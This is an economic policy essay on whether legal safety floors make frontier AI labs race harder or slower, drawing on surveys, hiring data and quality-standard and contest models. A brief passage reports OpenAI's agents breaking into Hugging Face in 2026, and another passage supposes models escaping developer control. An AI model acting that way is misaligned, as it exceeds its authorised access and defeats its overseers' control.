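Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the last one unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

The claim is even weaker for accidents. The damage from harmful medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so Alder's users would be at new risk however bad Cedar's model was. Each additional risky model also makes loss of control more likely. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

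Small increases can also add up, even when every assessment is accurate. Suppose that four labs each regard a 5 percent rise in total risk as too small to matter, and each relaxes its safeguards three times in a year, adding 5 percent each time. If the labs measure each rise from the current level of risk, the twelve steps increase total risk by about 80 percent (1.05<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.8), although no lab accepted a rise of more than 5 percent at any step. Measuring total risk against its level on a fixed date would reveal the increase, because each lab would then have to count what the others had already added.

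Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and still goes ahead, partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison with rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These requirements make such decisions slower and more visible but don't rule them out.

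### Three labs and an eight-week floor

An invented example shows how these clauses would combine with a legal floor. Suppose safeguards now add 12 weeks to each release at Alder, 8 at Birch and 4 at Cedar, and a longer delay means better protection. All three labs adopt the same clause and make full use of it. The table gives the delays in weeks at Alder, Birch and Cedar, in that order, once the labs have finished adjusting.

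| Clause | No legal floor | Legal floor of 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 4 | 12, 8, 8 |
| A lab may relax to a rival's level | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8 |
| A lab must match the most careful rival | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 |

If a clause lets companies relax their safeguards and there is no floor, Alder and Birch drop to Cedar's level. Alder releases each model 8 weeks sooner and Birch 4 weeks sooner, while Cedar changes nothing. Under OpenAI's wording, Alder and Birch would have to keep slightly more than 4 weeks of safeguards, because they must remain more protective than Cedar. But if Cedar later cut its safeguards to 2 weeks, they could reduce theirs again.

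The floor stops this slide. Cedar has to add 4 weeks, and the other two labs can't go below 8. In this case, the floor makes all three labs release later than they would have if the others had slid to 4 weeks.

Compared with the situation before the law, the result is less clear. The average is still 8 weeks, but Alder has become faster and Cedar slower. If the main danger is an attacker who looks for the weakest model, the public is safer because the shortest safeguards have doubled in length. If the main danger is accidents in ordinary use and Alder has most of the users, the public may be worse off.

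Alder doesn't have to relax to the legal minimum, and the floor gives it less reason to. Raising Cedar's 4 weeks to 8 cuts Alder's delay relative to Cedar from 8 weeks to 4. The wording of Alder's clause may also block it from relaxing. OpenAI may relax only if a rival lacks "comparable" safeguards, and a lab that meets a demanding legal standard might count as comparable. But the floor also makes relaxing easier to defend, because managers who would have been embarrassed to copy Cedar's 4 weeks can justify 8 weeks as what the law requires.

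If labs must match their most careful rival, they all end at 12 weeks with or without the law. The floor would still bring Cedar up to 8 weeks while it was catching up, and would keep it from dropping below that if it later abandoned the clause. Anthropic's actual promise is weaker than the one in the table. It promises to match a single better safeguard only if it could do so at comparable cost, and it need not delay a model to do it. If all three labs adopted that version, Birch and Cedar could stop well short of 12 weeks. If only Alder adopted it, nothing would change, because Alder has no more careful rival to match.

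The floor in the example works because the law fixes it at 8 weeks. If the law only required a lab's models to be no more dangerous than others on the market, Cedar's 4 weeks would become the standard. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies base their security on a comparison with openly available models, but it is less clear whether they may judge safety risks relative to competitors.

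A fixed floor still doesn't determine whether companies do more than it requires. Alder will keep its extra 4 weeks only if they bring it some benefit, such as customers or staff who notice and care about the difference.

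## Whether safety wins customers, staff and investors

Customers and staff can reward a careful lab only if they can tell it apart from a careless one, and customers usually can't do that for the dangers that most safety floors address.

### What a buyer can check

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search quality before paying, such as a model's price or its score on a public coding test. A buyer judges an experience quality by using the product. Within weeks, for example, a company learns how often a model goes offline or makes things up. A buyer can't judge a credence quality even after using the product. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

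Most of labs' work to prevent catastrophe produces a credence quality, one that customers can't judge even after using the product. Suppose Alder's safeguards cut the yearly chance that its model helps someone start an epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Even without them, a bank using the model would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing no such epidemic in five years, so it could learn almost nothing from experience about whether the safeguards worked.

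Customers can judge a model's reliability by using it. Data security is harder to judge, but a bank can demand an outside audit and a contract that makes the supplier pay for a leak. The bank has reason to do so because a leak would expose its customers' records. But an epidemic that a model helped cause would hurt the bank about equally whichever lab it had bought from. So even if the bank could measure catastrophic risk perfectly, it would have little commercial reason to pay Alder extra for reducing it. Better disclosure makes safety easier to judge but doesn't change this incentive.

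People often use "safety" for all of these qualities. VentureBeat presents Anthropic's safety work as a selling point with businesses, and quotes a director at the security company Palo Alto Networks who thought Anthropic had prioritized safety and security more than others. According to the article, the tools Anthropic uses to catch safety problems also catch inconsistent behaviour, which business customers dislike. Some safety work may therefore win customers because it also makes models more consistent, which customers can see.

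### Why businesses choose a model

Security and safety seemed to matter to many buyers in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, in which 46 percent of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new language model, while 44 percent gave price and 42 percent gave performance. These figures are too close for the ranking to mean much. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer, so we can't tell how many respondents, if any, were thinking of catastrophic risk.

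A year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and found that they consistently chose the most capable models over cheaper and faster ones. Only 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reached a similar view after surveying 100 executives at large companies. The executives said they adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because the models' capabilities had improved rapidly. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, so two investors with stakes in rival labs agree on what drives demand.

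Trust appears in their results, but in a commercial sense. Sixty-five percent of the companies preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. Over a third preferred closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, partly for data security. Eighty-one percent were using or testing three or more model families. A company that buys from three labs gives the safest one only part of its business, and it may add a new lab without dropping any.

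Experiments can isolate the value of a single quality better than surveys can. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of personalised AI bid more than theory predicted for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The label let users check before paying for a quality that people normally take on trust. But it also removed all uncertainty, which few real labels do, and no lab could honestly guarantee that there would be no catastrophe.

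Trust in AI may affect whether people will pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay something each month. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear link to the amount. The survey asked about trust in AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that a more trusted lab could charge more than its rivals.

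Neither study covers catastrophic risk, and apparently no published experiment has measured what buyers would pay to reduce it. The best evidence so far is what customers did after safety made the news.

### Two public tests in 2026

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million.

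Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude passed ChatGPT in US app downloads for the first time, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reports that US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as usual the day after OpenAI announced its deal, while downloads fell by 13 percent. Anthropic told reporters that more than a million people were signing up each day that week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). There appear to be no public figures on how many of these new users stayed.

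The same restrictions lost Anthropic a powerful customer, so a safety stance that attracts one audience can repel another. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the government formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which could force other contractors to drop Claude too.

This episode is the best evidence that a position on safety can move customers, but it has little bearing on most safety floors. Anyone who followed the news could see that Anthropic had refused the government and that OpenAI had signed, without having to judge the quality of a test for biological risk. A law that made both labs run the same tests would have left this difference intact.

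Business customers may also have responded to reputation. Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for US businesses, can see which labs its customers pay. *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic won about 70 percent of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. The two labs' coding tools were roughly comparable and OpenAI's was cheaper, so Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, doubted that performance alone explained the result. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", and pointed to celebrities and politicians who switched after OpenAI's deal. But the dispute did not come to a head until February 27, so the backlash can explain little of the February figure.

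Anthropic had also dropped its pause commitment that week, with no visible drop in customers. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 24.4 percent in February to 34.4 percent in April, when it overtook OpenAI, which had 32.3 percent. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* lists high costs, outages and worse results as threats to that lead, and does not mention the dropped commitment. This is weak evidence that customers didn't care, because the Pentagon dispute may have kept them from noticing the change.

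The second test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the Pentagon dispute, this incident concerned a lab's control over its own models, which is what safety floors mostly cover. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI was 39.5 percent before the break-in (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*), 39.8 percent in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*) and 40.6 percent in October (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

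Anthropic's share grew from 42.4 to 44.8 percent over the same period. It had gained 1.4 points in a single month before the incident, so its growth slowed afterwards. Any safety-minded businesses that left OpenAI for Anthropic were too few to show in these totals.

These figures count paying businesses, so they would miss a customer that cut its spending without cancelling. Worried customers also had no obviously safe alternative. Amodei acknowledged in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

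### What recruits and employees reward

Employees can judge a lab's safety better than customers can, because they learn on the job some of what customers have to take on trust. An engineer sees whether managers delay a release after a bad test result, and a recruit can ask friends who work there.

In Amodei's account of the race to the top, many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei makes a much weaker claim about customers or the media, where he thinks something similar happens "sometimes".

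Amodei has a stake in this account because he runs the lab that gains most from a reputation for safety, and he gives neither figures nor an example of a practice that spread in this way. New recruits have a reason to flatter their chief executive when explaining why they joined. A rival that adopts a practice may also be responding to a government or an accident. Imitation can be slow, too. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

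If the mechanism works as Amodei describes, a safety practice stops helping Anthropic recruit once rivals have copied it, and Anthropic then needs a new one. A floor that made the practice compulsory would end the advantage sooner.

Amodei nevertheless wants governments to require other labs to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. If Karpf is right, Anthropic must expect to gain more from its rivals' extra costs than it loses by no longer standing out on safety. Alternatively, Amodei may be willing to accept a commercial loss to make the whole industry safer. The proposals alone don't show which explanation is correct.

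Hiring data show that Anthropic attracts and keeps staff unusually well. The investment firm SignalFire found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives more recent figures from the data company Zeki. In 2025, 22 people joined Anthropic for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

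These numbers fit Amodei's explanation, but they also fit others. SignalFire (2025) credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and its products' popularity among developers. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' pay, the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. None of these reasons is about safety. Meta also hired more of the people leaving Google DeepMind than OpenAI did (21 percent against 14), although independent graders rate Meta's safety record lower than OpenAI's.

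A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of arrivals to departures whatever its reputation. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, compared with 27 percent at Google DeepMind. Testing Amodei's account would require asking recruits why they prefer one lab to another, ideally before they accept an offer and without the employer seeing their answers. No such survey appears to be public.

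### What investors hear

There also appear to be no data on whether investors pay more for a share in a safer lab. The closest evidence is Anthropic's S-1 from October 2026, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Such a warning protects a company from later lawsuits, so it reveals little about what investors want.

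In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its successors, it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If the lab best known for safety expected investors to reward caution, it would presumably have said more about it. One commentator's reading of one filing is thin evidence, but it suggests that investors reward speed more than restraint.

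### Safety grades and market share

If buyers rewarded safety, labs with better safety grades should tend to win more customers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The grades and scores below come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A score of 4.0 would be an A. The shares come from Ramp's payment data.

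| Lab | Safety grade, July 2026 | Businesses on Ramp paying it, early 2026 | Businesses on Ramp paying it, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 24.4% (February) | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 32.3% (April) | 40.6% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 4.7% (February) | No figure |
| xAI | F | Under 2% (February) | 6.3% |

The two labs with the best safety grades have the most customers, but they also make some of the most capable models, so the ranking doesn't show whether safety or capability attracted those customers. Google's share is hard to compare because many businesses get its models free with other Google software.

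xAI is the more useful case. Despite its failing grade, its share grew by 2.2 points in October alone, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian attributes the growth to a good coding product and a popular agent, and calls the company (which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI) the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. An F has evidently not kept businesses away.

The leaders' grades also differ little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by less than half a letter grade, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment. In existential safety, the index's category closest to catastrophic risk, no company scored above C- and most got a D or worse. Customers who wanted to reward a lab for controlling such risks would have had no strong candidate. As eWeek notes, the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, so buyers who read them would still have to take much of a model's safety on trust.

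### How much rivalry a floor could displace

The two Menlo surveys allow a rough estimate for business customers. If 11 percent change supplier in a year, and 46 percent of those cite security or safety among their reasons, then about 5 percent of customers switch at least partly for security or safety each year. Most of them probably care about data security or predictable behaviour, so the share that switches because of catastrophic risk should be well below 5 percent. The estimate combines figures from two different years and leaves out first-time buyers, who are very important in a growing market and may be more influenced by a lab's reputation.

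A floor on testing for catastrophic risk would therefore take few business customers away from a lab like Alder. A floor on data security or reliability could take away many more, because businesses can check those qualities and already pay for them. Consumers sometimes reward a lab for taking a public stand on how governments may use AI, but the usual testing rules don't require other labs to take the same stand.

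A testing floor could displace more competition over safety in hiring than in the contest for customers or investors. A few hundred researchers can matter more to a lab than thousands of customers, and some of them seem to choose an employer for its safety practices. It is not known how many would choose differently if the law made those practices universal. A floor would also equalise only the practices it named, so a lab could still attract recruits by publishing more safety research or being more willing to delay a model.

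The argument from Alder's side begins with the claim that safety wins customers, staff and investors. For catastrophic risk, that claim is weak for customers, unproven for investors and plausible for staff. Weak customer demand for safety also supports the opposing argument, because Birch and Cedar can test for one month instead of four without losing many customers.

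## How a minimum standard changes rivalry over quality

Some kinds of safety, such as data security, do win business. Economists call a law that sets a floor under them a minimum quality standard, because it bars products below a set quality. Economic models support the idea that such a floor makes rivals more alike and intensifies competition between them. They give much less support to the idea that rivals then compete harder on speed.

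### Two firms and one quality

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) gives the best-known account. In its model, two firms compete in two stages. First, each chooses the quality of its product and pays a development cost that rises with quality but doesn't depend on how many units it sells. Then, after seeing each other's choices, they set prices. All buyers prefer better products, but some will pay much more for quality than others.

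In a simplified model, each buyer wants at most one unit and values a product of quality q at t × q, where t is spread evenly across buyers from 0 (doesn't care about quality) to 1. Developing a product of quality q costs q²/2, and each further copy costs nothing. The firm with the better product is H, and the other is L.

The firms choose quality with the later price contest in mind, so the reasoning starts with prices. A buyer whose t equals (p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>)/(q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) is indifferent between the two products. Buyers who care more about quality choose H, and the rest choose L or buy nothing. When each firm charges the price that earns it most given the other's price, the result is:

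p<sub>H</sub> = 2q<sub>H</sub>(q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) / (4q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)

p<sub>L</sub> = q<sub>L</sub>(q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) / (4q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)

Both prices depend on the gap in quality. If the gap were zero, buyers would take the cheaper product, the firms would undercut each other until the price reached zero, and neither would recover its development cost. The firms therefore choose different qualities. With these tastes and costs, H chooses about 0.253 and L about 0.048, which agrees with the tables in Pezzino (2006), *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*. L could afford to develop a better product, but it would then be competing with a more similar rival.

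Now suppose a law sets a minimum quality of 0.08. H already offers three times as much, so the law doesn't require it to change anything.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of H | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| Quality of L | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Gap in quality | 0.205 | 0.180 |
| Price of H | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Price of L | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Profit of H | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
| Profit of L | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
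| Total gain to buyers | 0.043 | 0.053 |

L raises its quality to the minimum, which brings its product closer to H's. Price competition gets tougher, and H has to charge less. H then raises its own quality to widen the gap again, but this reverses only about a fifth of the narrowing. The extra quality adds little to H's profit. If H had kept its quality at 0.253, it would have charged about 0.094 and still earned about 0.0190.

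Buyers gain more than the two firms lose. Ronnen shows that a well-chosen standard leaves every buyer better off, and that the case for a standard is stronger when good products also benefit people who don't buy them, as safety products do.

If quality here means safety, H corresponds to Alder and L to Birch. The model supports two parts of the argument from Alder's side, since the floor narrows the difference between the labs and reduces Alder's profit by more than a fifth. But Alder responds by cutting its price and becoming slightly safer. It can't respond by speeding up capability development, because the model doesn't include capability.

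The effect depends on the height of the floor. A very low floor can help L, because it commits L to a better product and H responds by raising its own quality. In this example, that happens only when the floor is less than 1 percent above the quality L would have chosen without it. At a floor of about 0.096, twice L's own choice, L earns nothing, and above that it leaves the market. H would then choose a quality of 0.25 if it faced no threat of new entry, slightly less than it offered when it had a rival.

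### Where the models disagree

In Ronnen's model the firms set prices. In Valletti (2000), *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, they choose how much to supply, and the price adjusts until that amount sells. This softens competition, because a firm that has limited its supply in advance can't take the whole market by undercutting. Valletti finds that a mild standard then still benefits buyers, but both firms lose, and their combined losses exceed buyers' gains.

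AI labs fit neither model exactly. They publish prices, but their chips limit how many customers they can serve.

The effect of a standard also depends on the number of firms. Pezzino compares the two-firm results with those of two three-firm models, Scarpa's from 1998, in which firms set prices, and Pezzino's own, in which they choose quantities. The table shows what happens when a standard raises the lowest quality slightly above what the lowest-quality firm would have chosen.

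| Firms and what they set | Change in the best firm's quality per unit of increase in the lowest | Average quality | Profits | Buyers and firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, prices | +0.14 | Rises | Best firm loses, weaker one gains slightly | Gain |
| Two, quantities | +0.04 | Rises | Both lose | Lose |
| Three, prices | −0.06 | Falls | All lose | Lose slightly |
| Three, quantities | +0.01 | Rises | All lose | Lose |

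Buyers gain in all four cases, but the result is awkward for a regulator when three firms set prices. The middle firm raises its quality to stay ahead of the improved product below it, which brings it closer to the top firm. Competition between those two becomes so strong that the top firm prefers to spend less on development and offer slightly lower quality. If quality means safety, a floor that forces Cedar to improve makes Birch safer and Alder slightly less safe.

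The two-firm result is probably the least reliable guide to the leading AI labs, because there are more than two of them. But the responses are small in every case. The best firm's quality never changes by more than about a seventh as much as quality at the bottom.

Another difference is that Crampes and Hollander (1995), in *Duopoly and quality standards*, assume that better quality makes every unit more expensive to produce. Some safety work does add to the cost of each use, such as OpenAI's monitoring of every token. Ecchia and Lambertini (1995), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion*, summarise Crampes and Hollander as finding that a standard still raises overall welfare, but that the higher-quality firm's customers may be worse off unless the standard narrows the quality gap enough.

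In Ecchia and Lambertini's model, the two firms split the market equally and earn the same when there is no floor. When a regulator sets the floor that is best for buyers and firms combined, the quality gap shrinks by 29 percent and the higher-quality firm's market share drops to 36 percent. Its profit before fixed costs falls by 64 percent, while its rival's rises by 18 percent. A safety leader in this position would have good reason to look for an advantage other than safety, but the model doesn't include that option.

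They also find that a standard makes it harder for firms to sustain an agreement to keep prices high, provided buyers value quality enough, because firms are more tempted to break the agreement when their products are more similar. It is hard to say whether the same would hold for an agreement between labs to slow down, since that would concern the product itself rather than its price.

A floor can also keep new firms out. In Boccard and Wauthy (2004), *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, an established firm sells the best possible product, with a quality of 1, and a newcomer decides whether to enter. Without a floor, the newcomer chooses a quality of about 0.57 and earns about 0.021 before the cost of entry. Under a floor of 0.9 it would earn about 0.009, so it would stay out if entry cost 0.015.

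This effect would count against the claim that floors intensify the race, because fewer rivals would mean less pressure to favour speed, at least in the model that UChicago News describes. Boccard and Wauthy also cite a 1998 paper by Maxwell in which standards weaken the incentive to innovate over time. Both findings suggest slower progress, which a public that wants useful AI may see as a drawback.

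### Adding capability as a second quality

The claim that floors intensify capability competition requires a model with at least two qualities, so that firms can compete on something other than safety. Economists have studied such models since the 1990s, but mostly without regulation.

Researchers usually find that firms differ on one feature and match on the others. Irmen and Thisse (1996), in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, allow any number of features and find that if the dominant one matters enough to buyers, firms move as far apart as they can on it and as close as they can on the rest. Ansari, Economides and Steckel (1996), in *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, find the same pattern with two and three features. Both papers concern features on which tastes differ, such as sweetness, whereas everyone prefers a safer AI model to a less safe one at the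 same price.

Firms also differ on one quality and match on the rest when all buyers agree on what is better. Vandenbosch and Weinberg showed this in 1995 for two qualities that firms could raise only up to a limit. In Lauga and Ofek's model (*Product Positioning in a Two-Dimensional Vertical Differentiation Model*, 2011), firms differ on a single quality as long as quality isn't too expensive to provide. One big difference is enough to keep prices up, and matching the rival on everything else lets a firm appeal to as many buyers as possible.

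Capability is probably the dominant feature for AI, judging by what business customers choose. If so, a safety floor removes a difference that labs weren't relying on. Irmen and Thisse add that prices don't necessarily fall when products become more alike, because a large enough difference on the dominant feature still protects both firms. Equal safety then wouldn't produce the tougher price competition of Ronnen's model.

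In these economic models, one firm settles for being clearly worse on the dominant feature and charges less. But the leading labs don't seem to accept that role, perhaps because they expect future AI models to be worth far more than today's sales.

Barigozzi and Ma (2018), in *Product differentiation with multiple qualities*, show that the pattern also rests on the special assumptions that tastes are spread evenly and that improving one quality doesn't change the cost of improving another. They give BMW and Lexus as an example of firms that differ on several qualities, with one ahead on performance and the other on comfort.

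The costs of safety and capability are probably not independent in AI. A more capable model may need heavier safeguards, which would make safety more expensive. But safety tools that also catch inconsistent behaviour may make a good product cheaper to build.

### A floor in a model with two qualities

A numerical example from Barigozzi and Ma can show how a safety floor affects capability. Two firms each choose two qualities, here called capability (c) and safety (s). Making one unit costs ½c² + θcs + ½s², where θ is positive if improving one quality makes the other more expensive and negative if it makes the other cheaper. Buyers value both qualities, with tastes for each spread evenly between 1 and 2.

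The example has no regulation, but a floor is easy to add by solving the same equations with safety held at or above a minimum. In the table, the floor is the safer lab's starting level of safety. Where the labs start equally safe, the floor is above their shared level.

| Starting point | Alder before | Birch before | Safety floor | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety makes capability costlier (θ = ¼) | c = 0.4, s = 1.4 | c = 2, s = 1 | 1.4 | Alder 0.4, Birch 1.9 |
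| Safety makes capability cheaper (θ = −½) | c = 4, s = 3.5 | c = 2, s = 2.5 | 3.5 | Alder 4, Birch 2.5 |
| Separate costs, labs differ on capability | c = 2.25, s = 1.5 | c = 0.75, s = 1.5 | 2 | Alder 2.25, Birch 0.75 |
| Separate costs, labs differ on safety | c = 1.5, s = 2.25 | c = 1.5, s = 0.75 | 2.25 | One lab 2.25, the other 0.75 |

The top row is closest to the story of a careful lab and a fast one. The floor removes Alder's entire safety advantage, but Alder doesn't become more capable, because moving closer to Birch's capability would only bring tougher price competition. Birch becomes slightly less capable because each step in capability now costs it more. People who expect floors to restrain the race would predict this result.

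When safety work makes capability easier to improve, the floor raises capability, but only at Birch, the lab that was behind. The floor requires Birch to do safety work that also improves its product, so it catches up a little with the most capable lab, whose capability doesn't change.

The bottom row comes closest to the argument from Alder's side. The labs start equally capable and compete by offering different levels of safety. A floor of 2.25 makes that impossible, so they have to differ on capability, and the best model on the market becomes 50 percent more capable. Even here, only one lab advances. The other becomes less capable by the same amount, and the analysis doesn't determine which lab ends up ahead.

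This outcome also occurs only if the floor is high. With a floor of 1, the labs would still compete over safety, and Alder would raise its safety level from 2.25 to about 2.33, much as H does in Ronnen's model. The labs would stop competing this way only once the floor passed 1.5, the midpoint between their original levels.

The units are arbitrary, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Any stable outcome must satisfy Barigozzi and Ma's equations, but a solution to those equations may not be stable, and they fully checked only one of their numerical solutions. In their model, buyers can judge both qualities before paying and must buy from one of the two firms. The bottom row is therefore an unlikely starting point for catastrophic risk and a more plausible one for data security.

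*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also models AI as having two qualities, performance and safety, but its two firms are partners in a supply chain. One builds a general-purpose model and the other adapts it for a particular use. A weak floor that covers only the second firm can make the final product less safe than having no floor, presumably because the first firm can leave safety work to its partner. Stronger and better-placed rules can improve both safety and performance. The result suggests that whom a rule covers matters, but it can't show whether rival labs would race harder.

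### When labs compete for a single prize

In all these models, firms sell side by side and profit from being different from one another. Labs may instead see themselves as competing for one large prize, such as a dominant market position. Economists call this a contest, and the claim that floors intensify rivalry is more plausible in this setting. In the simplest contest, each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

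Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides how much to spend on capability. Alder's reputation for safety makes each unit of its spending count three times as much as Birch's. Each lab then does best by spending 18.75, and Alder wins three times out of four. Both hold back because Birch has little chance of winning and Alder can win without trying very hard. If a safety floor removes Alder's advantage, the contest becomes even and each lab spends 25, a third more than before.

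Equal safety can therefore lead to more effort on capability, even if customers don't switch from one feature to another. The size of the effect depends on how large the safety advantage was. If Alder's reputation made its spending count 1.5 times as much, the floor would raise spending by about 4 percent. At 1.1 times, the increase would be only about 0.2 percent. Customers respond weakly to safety news, which suggests that the advantage for catastrophic risk is near the bottom of that range, though it could be larger among recruits.

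By the same arithmetic, a floor can also reduce spending. Suppose Birch has a better sales network that makes its spending count three times as much, and Alder's reputation for safety exactly offsets this. The contest is even and each lab spends 25. A floor that removes Alder's advantage makes the contest uneven, and both labs cut their spending to 18.75. Equal safety therefore intensifies this kind of contest when the safest lab is already the favourite, but weakens it when a safety advantage keeps an otherwise weaker lab competitive. Anyone judging a rule needs to know whether the safest lab is ahead or behind in other respects.

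Timing can matter too. In *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012) study players who choose long-run efforts, see their rivals' choices, and then choose short-run efforts. These players always spend less in total than players who choose everything at once. If labs are similar, letting them see one another's long-term investments might weaken competition over the next release, though labs keep much of that information secret.

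Labs that end up spending more on speed could in principle agree to spend less. But in an earlier model of contests with several activities, Arbatskaya and Mialon found that players can't agree to restrict an activity if it is cheap enough to use. Labs with plenty of money and chips are therefore the least likely to agree on a limit among themselves.

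## How a safety floor changes the incentive to move fast

These contest models include the rewards of speed but not its dangers. If haste can cause a catastrophe that also ruins the labs, each lab has a selfish reason to hold back. A safety floor weakens that reason by making haste less dangerous, so labs might race harder even if customers never chose between them on safety.

### When a lab accepts a month's delay

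The most direct test is Gan's model of three labs racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize representing commercial leadership. Reaching this level of AI early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

In the model, having a capable system in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of research at the starting safety share of 5 percent cuts the risk at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also faces the monthly risk at that level for longer.

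Gan sums up this trade-off as the value of a month, V. V is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A risk of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If V is 8.3 percent, a month's delay by every lab reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.083. That would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

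A lab deciding whether to slow down by a month on its own compares three things:

1. **Less danger.** The lab controls only its own part of the industry's danger. With N labs, its delay reduces the total by V/N.
2. **Later profits.** Everything it hopes to earn arrives a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r, set at 0.25 percent.
3. **Worse odds of the prize.** Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08 (k = 0.075). A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. The prize makes up half of the industry's value (p = 0.5), so a month's delay costs the lab k(N − 1)p/N, or 2.5 percent of what it expects to earn.

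The lab accepts the delay only if the benefit covers both costs. Multiplying through by N gives the condition at which racing labs stop speeding up:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls this the hurdle, because a lab will accept a month of delay only if it is worth at least that much.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all arrive together and no lab's odds of winning the prize change. The labs also jointly weigh all of the danger instead of a third of it. The condition for accepting delay becomes V = r, or 0.25 percent a month, which is about a thirty-third of the 8.3 percent that each lab requires when deciding alone.

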